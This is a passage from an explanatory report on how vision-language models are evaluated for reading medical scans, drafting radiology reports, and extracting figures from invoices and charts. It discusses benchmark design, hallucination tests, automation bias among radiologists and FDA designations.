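A model may also give a different diagnosis when given the same scan again. In the first RadLE study, each of the five models read all 50 cases three times. Datta and colleagues measured agreement between runs with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53 and Grok-4 0.41. Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa of about zero, but it got nearly every case wrong in every run, and kappa is uninformative when the diagnostic scores hardly vary.

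Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in three API runs, or 52% to 60%. Datta and colleagues call this stable. The variation is small enough to distinguish the model from GPT-5, which scored 30%, but too large to distinguish it from a model only a few points away.

Two runs with similar totals can also differ on individual cases. If each diagnoses 28 of 50 scans correctly, they could have all 28 in common or as few as six. A patient has only one scan, so consistency on each case matters more than a steady average. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared two generations of models on 106 multiple-choice questions with images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were more accurate than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but not always more consistent. They answered about 68% and 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for specialists.

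The problem persists in models from late 2026, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

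Penalties make a score more sensitive to this variation. If a fully confident diagnosis on RadLE 2.0 changes from right to wrong, the model's score drops by 20 points, because it misses the 10 points for a correct answer and loses another 10 as a penalty. The 231-point gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 equals about 12 such changes in 200 cases. Gemini 3 Pro's best and worst runs on the first version differed by four cases out of 50. The radiologists' lead is probably real, but models within 100 points of each other could easily swap places if the lab ran the test again.

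A hospital could also use this variation by running a model two or three times on each scan and sending any disagreement to a radiologist, much as Kalai and colleagues did with factual questions. This takes two or three times as much computing, but it doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. It would not catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 mini often did on the reworded X-ray questions.

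### Harder cases than a hospital usually sees

Datta and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and they acknowledge that the results do not describe routine work. A radiologist would normally have the patient's history, earlier scans and a full set of images rather than a single image. Each human group also had only four people.

Choosing hard cases also affects how well calibrated a model appears. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain pattern on a scan have pneumonia and the other 10% have a rare disease. A model that diagnoses pneumonia with 90% confidence is well calibrated in an ordinary hospital, but would look very overconfident on a test made up mostly of the rare exceptions. Comparing models with radiologists on RadLE is fairer than looking at the models' scores alone, because the radiologists read the same unusual mix of cases. However, a hospital cannot expect a confidence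 threshold taken from RadLE to work on everyday scans.

Enriched test sets can distort other measures of reliability too. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that tells radiologists how far to trust an AI reading of a mammogram. The system caught 93% of the cancers (its sensitivity), and 94.6% of its all-clears were correct (its negative predictive value). In routine screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a system that cleared everyone would have a negative predictive value above 99%. The study probably included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, and both the predictive value and the number of cases worth handing over would change with a normal mix.

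The penalty itself is a judgement about harm. RadLE 2.0 takes away as much for a confident error as it gives for a confident correct answer, which makes answering worthwhile at anything above a 50% chance of being right. Few hospitals would want a system to diagnose cancer on those odds. On the other hand, RadLE charges nothing for "I don't know", while a real handover takes up a radiologist's time. If handing over a case costs *h* points, answering pays when

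*p* > (*L* − *h*)/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a handover penalty (*h*) of 0.2 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 70%. A clinic with few radiologists would set *h* higher and accept more errors in exchange for shorter waits.

A single *L* also penalises all wrong diagnoses equally. Mistaking one harmless cyst for another carries the same penalty as calling a tumour a cyst, although only the second mistake delays treatment. A hospital that cares about the difference needs a separate penalty for each kind of mistake, and doctors have to set those penalties before anyone compares the models.

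## AI drafts of radiology reports in working hospitals

In hospitals where AI drafts radiology reports and radiologists sign them, a confident error reaches the patient only if the radiologist leaves it in. How often that happens depends on which mistakes the drafts contain and how many of them the radiologist notices. A benchmark such as RadLE penalizes confident errors but scores the model alone, so it cannot predict how often they will reach patients.

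### From image to signed report

A radiologist normally looks at the images, checks the patient's history and dictates a report, which other doctors use to decide on treatment. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a first draft for a senior radiologist to correct. With AI drafting, a model writes the first draft, usually before anyone has opened the case. The radiologist then compares it with the images, edits it and signs it.

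Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago, began using such a system in 2023. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The hospitals trained their own model, which was tiny compared with a commercial chatbot: its image encoder had 86 million parameters and its language model had 125 million. It received the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, presumably to match that person's style. It typically finished a draft in three seconds, and the radiologist could then select the draft as a template in the hospital's usual reporting software.

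### Live use at Northwestern

From November 2023 to April 2024, radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The researchers compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they started using the model. Both sets had the same split between chest and other X-rays. The average time to document a case fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed over the same period.

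The average saving of 29.4 seconds had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true figure could be as low as 8 seconds or as high as 51. Only 12 radiologists contributed chest X-rays and 15 contributed the other X-rays, and some used the model far more than others. Leaving out any one radiologist changed the result little. But nobody assigned cases to the model at random, and radiologists may have chosen the template more often when the X-ray looked simple.

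Other radiologists reviewed 800 signed reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. Their four-point scale separated errors in critical findings, which would change the patient's immediate treatment, from lesser errors. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections issued after signing were about equally common, with 17 for reports that used the model and 16 for those that did not.

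These checks would have detected a large decline in quality, but they could easily have missed a small but serious one. Suppose 1% of ordinary reports contain a critical error and AI drafts double that to 2%. Among 400 reports of each kind, the reviewers would expect to find four errors and eight, a difference that chance often produces. The team would have needed about 2,300 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The reviewers also gave unanimous ratings to only 61.4% of the reports. The count of corrections is no more sensitive, since 17 against 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to twice the old one, and the count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

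Both checks also looked only at signed reports, so they do not show how many errors the drafts contained or what share the radiologists caught. The team did find that radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other X-rays. But this count does not separate changes of style from corrections of errors such as a missed fracture.

### What the drafts said about collapsed lungs

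A separate part of the study gives a partial view of errors in the drafts. The team built a program that searched each draft for an urgent pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that the patient's doctors were not already expecting. From February to April 2024, the program ran on 97,651 X-rays in shadow deployment, meaning it processed live cases but sent no alerts to doctors.

According to the radiologists' final reports and records of their calls, 33 X-rays showed such a pneumothorax. The program flagged 24 of them (72.7%). In the nine it missed, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologist had described all but one of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain. A radiologist who signed such a draft without looking closely would have ruled out a condition that led to a call to the patient's doctors.

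Huang and colleagues also report a specificity of 99.9%, which means that the program raised alerts for almost no patients without a pneumothorax. A program that never raised an alert would score 100%, so the alerts are more informative. There were 78, just over one a day. Of these, 56 were for a real pneumothorax and 30 led to a call to the doctors treating the patient.

The same data show how a careful draft could help. One patient with a large pneumothorax was sent home from the emergency department because the preliminary human reader had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The silent alerts were ready about 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically took 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team.

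### Scoring a draft against a radiologist's report

Most researchers do not have 800 blind reviews, so they usually compare each draft with a radiologist's report on the same image. There are three main ways to do this.

The oldest way to evaluate a draft report is to measure how much its wording overlaps with that of a reference report. BLEU and ROUGE, first used for translations and summaries, count shared words and short phrases. BERTScore uses a language model to also give credit for words with similar meanings. A second approach is to extract the medical findings from both reports and compare them. RadGraph, for example, identifies findings, body parts and the relations between them. In the third approach, human experts or another AI model grade each error by how much harm it could do.

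An invented reference report reads, "The heart size is normal and there is no pneumothorax on the right side." The first draft below changes one word, and the second gives the same findings in different words.

| Draft | Word overlap (F1) | Findings that match | Graded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart size is normal and there is a pneumothorax on the right side." | 93% | 1 of 2 | One critical error |
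| "Normal cardiac silhouette. No right pneumothorax." | 40% | 2 of 2 | None |

The first draft shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference, so it scores 93% although it could lead a doctor to put a tube into a healthy patient's chest. The correct draft scores 40%. The same problem arises when a draft changes "a" to "no" and so omits a real pneumothorax.

Matching the findings ranks these two drafts in the right order, provided the software handles the word "no" correctly. In a longer report, matching can reward a draft that calls everything normal, just as an uneven set of yes-or-no questions can reward a constant answer. If 19 of 20 findings are normal, that draft matches 95% of them. Some researchers therefore extract only the abnormal findings. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to do this for chest X-ray reports when they compared five report-writing systems.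 To make the comparison fair, they gave every system a single frontal X-ray and withheld earlier reports, side views and the patient's details. A hospital would normally supply some of these, so the ranking may not match how the systems perform in use.

Grading the errors comes closest to measuring harm, but it is slow and still depends on a reference. A grader who sees only the AI draft and the original radiologist's report will count a real finding that only the model caught as an invention, and will not count a finding that both missed.

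### What 101 studies measured

The choice of score matters because most published studies report similarity and few report harm. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Only 36 reported any clinically relevant result, such as errors, expert ratings or time. Six had usable data on safety and 11 on the work of editing. In 66 of the 101, the model wrote its reports with no clinician involved until the evaluation. Only five studies were prospective or took place in real working conditions.

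The reviewers judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and rated 86 at high or serious risk. Researchers often did not say what happened when a model failed to produce a usable report. If they leave those cases out, the model looks better than it would to a radiologist who has to deal with them. Definitions of an error also varied so much that the reviewers could not combine any results across studies. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

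In the largest safety comparison in the review, Hong and colleagues (2025) had readers give 8,580 ratings to AI-written chest X-ray reports and 8,580 to radiologist-written ones.

| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepted the report | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Reader judged that it missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Reader judged that it included a false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |

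The AI reports were slightly worse than the radiologists' reports on all three measures. Several ratings concern the same X-ray, so the effective sample is smaller than 8,580 and the differences are less certain than they look. Readers also rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so a model that reproduced those reports perfectly would have failed just as often by this standard.

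Tanno and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians whether they preferred an AI report or a clinician's. At least half of the raters considered the AI report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Ties count in the model's favour, so the 77.7% does not mean that clinicians usually preferred the AI report. Both kinds of report also contained clinically significant errors, which a preference rating does not reveal.

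Editing a draft can take more time than the draft saves. Serapio and colleagues (2024) tested a model that wrote the impression, the short conclusion of a report, from a radiologist's findings. Readers spent 18.3 seconds editing the model's impressions and 12.2 seconds editing those by a radiologist, and they changed about twice as many words in the model's. By contrast, in a brain MRI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), AI help cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, and junior radiologists benefited most. These results do not necessarily conflict with each other or with Northwestern's, because whether a draft saves time depends on the task, the quality of the draft and how carefully the radiologist checks it.

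Time savings are hard to interpret because a radiologist who trusts the drafts and skims them will be faster than one who checks every line. Some of the saving could therefore come from less checking. Northwestern's review of signed reports was a sensible guard against this, though limited by its size.

### Models compared with ordinary hospital care

An AI's error rate should be compared with the error rate in ordinary practice, which is rarely zero. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, provide some of the strongest evidence in favour of the models. They gave ten models from late 2025 the scans, radiology reports, laboratory results and doctors' notes of patients at Chris Hani Baragwanath, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists worked out the correct diagnosis for 300 cases. The researchers compared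 the panels' diagnoses with the models' and with those the ward doctors had recorded at the time, and scored both.

On average, all ten models scored significantly higher than the ward on diagnosis and on the safety of the treatment that would follow from it. The ward did better than GPT-5.1, the best model, in at most 18% of case-by-case comparisons. The models received very low safety scores about as often as the ward, or less often. GPT-5 Mini, which cost about two cents per case, scored within 5% of the best model.

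The researchers had chosen 161 of the cases because the models' diagnoses differed from the ward's, which could have distorted the comparison. But the models also did better on the other 139, which were mostly a random sample. The format is a more serious concern, because busy ward doctors often wrote no list of alternative diagnoses, and the quality of that list made up 20% of the score. Three AI models did almost all the scoring. Their scores matched those of the specialist panels more closely than a second group of specialists' scores did, and showed no bias towards models from their own developers, but the researchers had only 30 human ratings of ward diagnoses to check them against.

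The models also differed in how many cases they answered. The two Claude models answered only about 65%, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time and some patients had hundreds. The averages leave out the unanswered cases, many of which involved CT or MRI scans.

The study is weaker evidence of how well the models read images, because they were given the radiologists' written reports and everything the doctors had noted, as well as the scans. Adding the written reports to the scans improved scores by about 6%. A model could do well by combining facts that people had already extracted, while a drafting system has to find the abnormality itself. The result is therefore better evidence for using AI as a second opinion on the whole case than for having it draft scan reports.

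### Whether the radiologist catches the error

Developers of drafting systems rely on radiologists to catch errors, so a more accurate model may not improve the signed reports if radiologists check its drafts less carefully. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports, 50 of them with serious errors, and radiologists catch 80% of those, leaving ten. If a better model makes serious errors in only 20 reports, but radiologists have come to trust it and catch only half, ten reports with serious errors still remain.

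Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A team at Seoul National University Hospital studied it in an experiment published in *Radiology* on August 11, 2026. Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI model. The researchers assigned one of two assistants at random, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. The better assistant was right 76% of the time and the worse one 27%, and both gave reasons for their diagnoses.

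Better-argued reasons made readers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. AuntMinnie reports that higher-quality reasons lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). The second figure is a 71% increase in the odds of acceptance, not in the acceptance rate. If readers accepted 30% of incorrect suggestions with weaker reasons, for example, they would accept about 42% with better ones.

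In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, for a patient with a mass in the chest wall. Its description of the scan was persuasive, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, a diabetic patient had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five got it right after reading the model's explanation.

Expertise offered the best protection against accepting a wrong suggestion, with an odds ratio of 0.54. In the example above, experts would still accept about 19% of wrong suggestions, down from 30%.

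The experiment does not prove that good writing caused the extra mistakes, because the researchers randomised the assistant but not the quality of the reasons. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for and harder to reject, so the case itself could explain both the good writing and the mistakes. The task also differed from editing a routine draft, since the cases came from a teaching collection and the readers chose from a list of options. The two assistants differed in more than accuracy. The better one was GPT-5 working from radiologists' written descriptions, while the worse one was the older GPT-4o looking at the images. The jump from 27% to 76% therefore combines a newer model with expert help, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

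There is some evidence that AI gives less reliable help to the people who need it most. AuntMinnie describes another study, in which 12 readers wrote descriptions of 40 brain MRI scans and GPT-4.1 made suggestions based on those descriptions. The accuracy of the suggestions closely followed the quality of the descriptions. If an inexperienced reader overlooks a sign, the description will omit it and the model cannot use it.

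Omissions in a draft are probably harder to catch than inventions. If a draft mentions a nodule in the left lung, the radiologist can look there and see whether it exists. If the draft leaves out a nodule, the radiologist finds it only by searching the whole image as if there were no draft. Reading the images before opening the draft would help, but would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

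Errors can go unnoticed even by many readers under no time pressure. In a 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models, an AI-written report on a head scan mentioned the "basilar ganglia". No such structure exists, and the phrase combines the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Dozens of researchers were named on the paper, but the mistake became widely known only in August 2025, when The Verge reported that a neurologist had noticed it. Google described it as a misspelling. Most specialists would guess what the report meant, so the harm may have been small, but the example shows how easily readers can mentally correct a plausible term without noticing that it is wrong.

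### What the FDA's breakthrough designations mean

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise a tool that drafts reports from images before companies can sell it. In 2026, the agency gave several of these tools a "breakthrough device" designation, an earlier and much weaker step than authorisation.

The first designation went in March to Cognita Chest X-Ray, from a company owned by the large practice Radiology Partners. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, cites the developer's preliminary internal figures: an 18% gain in efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in detecting various findings. The detection improvements are hard to judge without the starting rates. A 65% improvement could mean that radiologists found 33 of 100 cases instead of 20.

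Aidoc, another radiology AI company, announced in June that its First Read tool had received an FDA breakthrough designation. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the company is developing the tool to draft reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation applies only to the tool's use in detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026).

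The FDA's Breakthrough Devices programme is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. It gives companies more frequent contact with the agency, more flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority when they apply for authorisation. Designation does not mean that the FDA has found a tool safe or effective, and the agency does not usually explain why a device qualified. Nearly 1,300 products have received the designation. Harrison.ai, in a November 2026 press release about its own draft-reporting tool (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*), says 16% have gone on to receive marketing authorisation.

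Neither Cognita's tool nor Aidoc's was authorised when Palmer wrote in June, and no clearance of either had become public by early December. But both tools already process patients' scans, because hospitals and radiology practices can use unauthorised tools in research studies that an ethics board has approved.

*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared software that helps radiologists detect and locate lung nodules, pneumothorax and other abnormalities. Like the drafting tools, the software derives from a large general-purpose imaging model, but it points out findings for the radiologist to assess. The FDA has long tested such products one finding at a time.

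A draft report is harder to test because it can include thousands of different findings, each with a location, a size and a comparison with earlier scans. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of findings a tool checks for. Suppose it checks for 100 and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the patients who don't have it. If these errors are independent, about 63% of healthy patients would get a draft with at least one false finding. Reducing that to roughly 10% would require an error rate of about 0.1% for each finding.

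Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models vary a lot but are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still hallucinate. A wrong measurement may change only one number in the report, so it would have little effect on an overall similarity score.

The agency still seems to be working out what evidence to require. In September 2026, it awarded Cognita a $1.29 million contract to develop and validate a method in which several language models evaluate AI-written reports as a jury, using a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Some such method is probably necessary, since no panel of radiologists could grade a million reports. The Johannesburg study also suggests that an AI jury can agree reasonably well with specialists.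 But that jury never saw the scans, so on radiology reports it would miss the same errors as any grader who compares only the two texts. A company that wants approval for a drafting tool also has an obvious conflict of interest when it helps design the test for such tools.

### Clearance and patient outcomes

Even full clearance would not show that patients do better. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that they could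 link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had results on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

The search covered only public evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that manufacturers also report to the FDA in private. Patient outcomes are a demanding standard for a tool whose main purpose is to save radiologists time. A missed nodule may not harm the patient for years, and many other things affect whether that patient recovers. The rate of critical errors in signed reports would be a more practical measure for a drafting system, and it would show the combined effect of the draft and the human check.

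Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by trials at several hospitals with at least 2,000. Studies of that size would be a large improvement on current practice, but still too small to reliably detect a doubling of critical errors like the one in the Northwestern example.

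## Reading invoices, statements and charts in finance

Invoices and bank statements consist mostly of numbers. Companies can use vision-language models to copy amounts, dates and account numbers from scanned pages into their accounts, and analysts can use them to read charts. A misread amount usually looks normal, but unlike in radiology, a company can catch many errors without an expert, because totals have to add up and it often holds a second record of the same payment.

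### Recognising characters and guessing them

Businesses have long used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text. Traditional OCR splits a line into characters and compares each shape with stored ones. It makes plenty of mistakes, but many are easy to spot. If it reads a smudged 5 as the letter S, the result is "$1,2S0.00", and a program that accepts only numbers will reject it. Many OCR engines also give a confidence score for each character or word, so a clerk can check those with low scores.

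A vision-language model, by contrast, chooses each token partly from what usually comes next, which helps with words. If a stain covers the "o" in "invoice", only one letter fits, and the model will almost certainly supply it. But if the stain covers the 2 in "$1,250.00", any digit would fit, and the rest of the page may not show which is right. The model can still write one, with no sign that it guessed. OCR differs only in degree, since many modern OCR engines use neural networks that also learn which characters tend to follow each other.

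Office machines silently changed numbers long before vision-language models existed. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, by the German computer scientist David Kriesel, describes how Xerox machines did this in 2013. According to Digital Trends, his copy of a building plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. Elsewhere, a 6 sometimes became an 8, or an 8 became a 6. According to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013), Kriesel knew faulty OCR was not the cause because he had switched it off.

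*Xerox Copiers Found to Futz With the Numbers in Scanned Docs* (Suciu, 2013) attributes the altered numbers to the copiers' compression software, and reports that the machines also changed prices and that other people reproduced the fault. To make files smaller, this kind of compression stores one picture of a symbol and reuses it wherever another symbol looks nearly the same. In a small or faint font, a 6 can look enough like an 8 for the software to substitute one for the other.

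The scanner copied its wrong digit from elsewhere on the page, while a vision-language model generates one from patterns it learned in other documents. In both cases, the wrong digit is as crisp as the right ones. The error on the building plan was noticeable because a large room was labelled with a small number, but a reader may have no such clue that a price on an ordinary invoice is wrong.

### How the usual score treats a wrong digit

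Researchers often score document reading with average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), the standard measure for the scanned-document test DocVQA. Models mostly failed DocVQA without the images, so the text-only control showed little wrong with the test. Its weakness is in how ANLS scores numbers.

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For each answer, the evaluator calculates

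similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer string.

ANLS counts a similarity of 0.5 or less as zero and then averages the scores over all questions. Suppose the correct answer is "$1,250.00", which has nine characters.

| Model's answer | Character edits | ANLS | Error in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$1,250.00 | 1 | 0.90 | $2,500 |
| $7,250.00 | 1 | 0.89 | $6,000 |
| $1,250.08 | 1 | 0.89 | $0.08 |
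| 1250.00 | 2 | 0.78 | None |
| 1250 | 5 | 0 | None |

An answer that is wrong by $6,000 gets the same score as one that is wrong by eight cents, and both score higher than the correct amount written without its dollar sign and comma. Partial credit makes sense for names and addresses, where a reader can still understand a word with one wrong letter, but a single wrong digit changes an amount.

Averaging makes one-digit errors harder to see. A model with an ANLS of 0.95 on nine-character amounts might read 95% of them perfectly and score zero on the rest, or it might get one digit wrong in 45% of them, since each such error lowers the score for that amount by only a ninth of a point.

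A better rule for amounts converts both strings to numbers and counts the answer as correct only if the numbers are equal. This accepts "1250" and rejects "$7,250.00". It still treats errors of eight cents and $6,000 alike, so an organisation also has to decide how much each kind of error costs it.

### From fields to whole documents

An accounts department processes whole invoices, and one wrong field can be enough to send a payment to the wrong place. If a model reads each field correctly with probability *p* and a document has *n* fields, the chance of at least one error is

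1 − *pⁿ*,

provided the errors are independent. With 99% accuracy and 20 fields, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

| Accuracy per field | Invoices with an error (20 fields) | Statements with an error (100 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.95% | 1% | 5% |

If each invoice has 20 fields and errors occur independently, a company that wants errors in no more than 1% of its invoices needs about 99.95% accuracy per field, or one wrong field in 2,000.

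Real errors are rarely independent, because a bad scan affects many fields at once. Among 10,000 invoices with 20 fields each, 99% accuracy means 2,000 wrong fields. Only 1% of invoices would contain an error if all 2,000 were in the same 100 unreadable invoices, but 20% would if each were in a different invoice. The 18% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case, and the true rate depends on how the errors cluster. Clustered errors are also easier to deal with, since a company can set bad scans aside before the model reads them.

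Combining the two measures can hide even more. Suppose a model changes one digit in one nine-character field of every invoice and reads the other 19 fields perfectly. Its ANLS would be 0.994, although every invoice would contain an error.

### Text that is blurred or covered

Most document tests use pages that a person can read, so they don't measure how often a model fills in a missing character or how often it reports that a character is unreadable. KIE-HVQA, from 2025, measures both. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, a June 2026 paper on reducing hallucination, still used it. The paper also describes TextHalu-Bench, which tests models on text in everyday scenes and concentrates on cases where what a model learned in training can override what the picture shows.

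In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built KIE-HVQA, a 400-item test set, at ByteDance. They took receipts, forms and invented identity cards and blurred or covered parts of the text that held the answers. A model should copy every character it can read, flag those that are partly covered as unclear, and leave a space for any it can't read.

The first three columns below show average similarity to the right answer, calculated with the ANLS formula but without its cut-off at 0.5. The last column shows results on the standard test OCRBench for extracting information from ordinary images.

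| | Legible characters | Unclear characters | Final reading | Ordinary images (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 163 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 125 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after special training | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 183 |

GPT-4o got more than 80% of the ordinary items right but scored only 32% for its final readings of damaged text. A company that chose the model based on its results on ordinary items would not have known how poorly it read damaged text.

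However, invented characters cannot explain all of that gap. If a model invented one hidden digit in an eight-character amount and read the rest correctly, its final reading would still score 87.5%. An average of 32% requires much bigger mismatches, such as extra words or empty replies. GPT-4o also scored worse on legible characters than on unclear ones, which is hard to explain by difficulty seeing the characters alone. The models had to sort characters into categories as well as read them, and some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with that unusual format. The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a model invents a digit.

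The same problem affects the comparison with the specially trained model. To train it, He and colleagues first used worked examples of the task and then reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate transcription and correct handling of unclear characters. It averaged 58% over the three measures, about 28 points above GPT-4o. Some of that gain must come from learning the format. The researchers also took training and test images from some of the same public collections.

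The comparison of different rewards is more informative, because every version had learned the format. After the worked examples alone, the model scored 57.3% on unclear characters. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only legible characters lowered this to 44.2%, while rewarding all three measures raised it to 61.3%. The model scored at least 50% on legible characters with both rewards. If a developer rewards a model only for reading clean text, the model may get worse at handling damaged text, and a test on clean pages would not detect the change.

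It is also uncertain which characters were unreadable, because He et al. used several AI models, including versions of GPT and Qwen, to judge whether each damaged character was visible. A company can avoid this uncertainty in its own tests by covering a digit completely. Any digit the tested model then reports in that position is invented, unless the rest of the page determines it.

### Questions that a chart cannot answer

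A chart can be legible and still not contain the answer. If an analyst asks for 2025 sales when the chart ends in 2024, the model should reply that the figure is missing. It should also correct an analyst who asks why profits rose in a year when they fell. The overall accuracy figure from Chartography, the chart-reading test in Anthropic's reports, does not separate these cases.

*ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with 1,062 questions about charts. Of these, 239 are normal questions, 344 ask about information missing from the chart, 210 contain a claim that contradicts the chart, and 269 have nothing to do with it. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained a hallucination.

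| Answers without a hallucination | Normal questions | Contradictory questions | All unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 70.7% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 49.5% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6% | 19.0% | 55.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5 mini did best of these four models on normal questions, but it accepted false claims roughly nine times in ten. A benchmark of only normal questions would rank the four in the opposite order to a benchmark of only unanswerable questions. Some of the smaller open models did badly on both kinds of question.

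Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort barely changed its overall score, from 34.4% to 34.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model misreads a chart, further reasoning tends to build on the mistake.

The overall score favors declining to answer, the opposite of an ordinary benchmark's bias, because 77% of the questions have no answer. A model that declined every question would be useless for reading charts, but it would presumably score about 77% and beat every model tested. Even if the judge gave it no credit on the contradictory questions because it had not corrected the false claim, it would score 58%, still above Qwen's 54%.

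The best choice therefore depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. On these figures, Qwen gives acceptable answers more often than GPT-5 mini only if more than about 40% of the questions are unanswerable. The share is probably much lower in most offices, so GPT-5 mini would be more accurate there. But its failures are worse than a plain misreading, because they confirm a false belief the analyst already holds.

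The charts came from scientific papers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that business charts may give different results. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, drafted the questions, though people checked them. The models tested are at least a year old, so the size of the gaps may well have changed, but a company can easily repeat the test by taking charts from its own reports and asking about a year or product they don't show.

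### A hallucination penalty on financial images

Two benchmarks from 2025 use financial images. One of them, *FinMMR* (2025), contains 4,300 questions that require calculations from images such as earnings reports and share-price charts. It adds 3,938 distractors to half of the questions because real financial material usually contains more than the reader needs.

The other benchmark, *FinMME* (Luo, Kou and colleagues, 2025), includes a penalty for hallucination. It has 11,099 questions about 4,458 images, mostly from professional research reports. A team of 20 annotators, eight of them experts, spent about 800 hours checking the questions and answers. Some questions have one right answer, some have several, and some require a calculation.

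Their main measure, FinScore, is

*F* × (1 − *P*).

*F* is the model's average score, with each area of finance counting equally. *P* is the average share of its selections that were wrong. Gemini Flash 2.0 had an average score of 51.9 but a FinScore of 20.1. GPT-4o averaged 46.6, with a FinScore of 15.3. Every model scored below 40% on the calculations.

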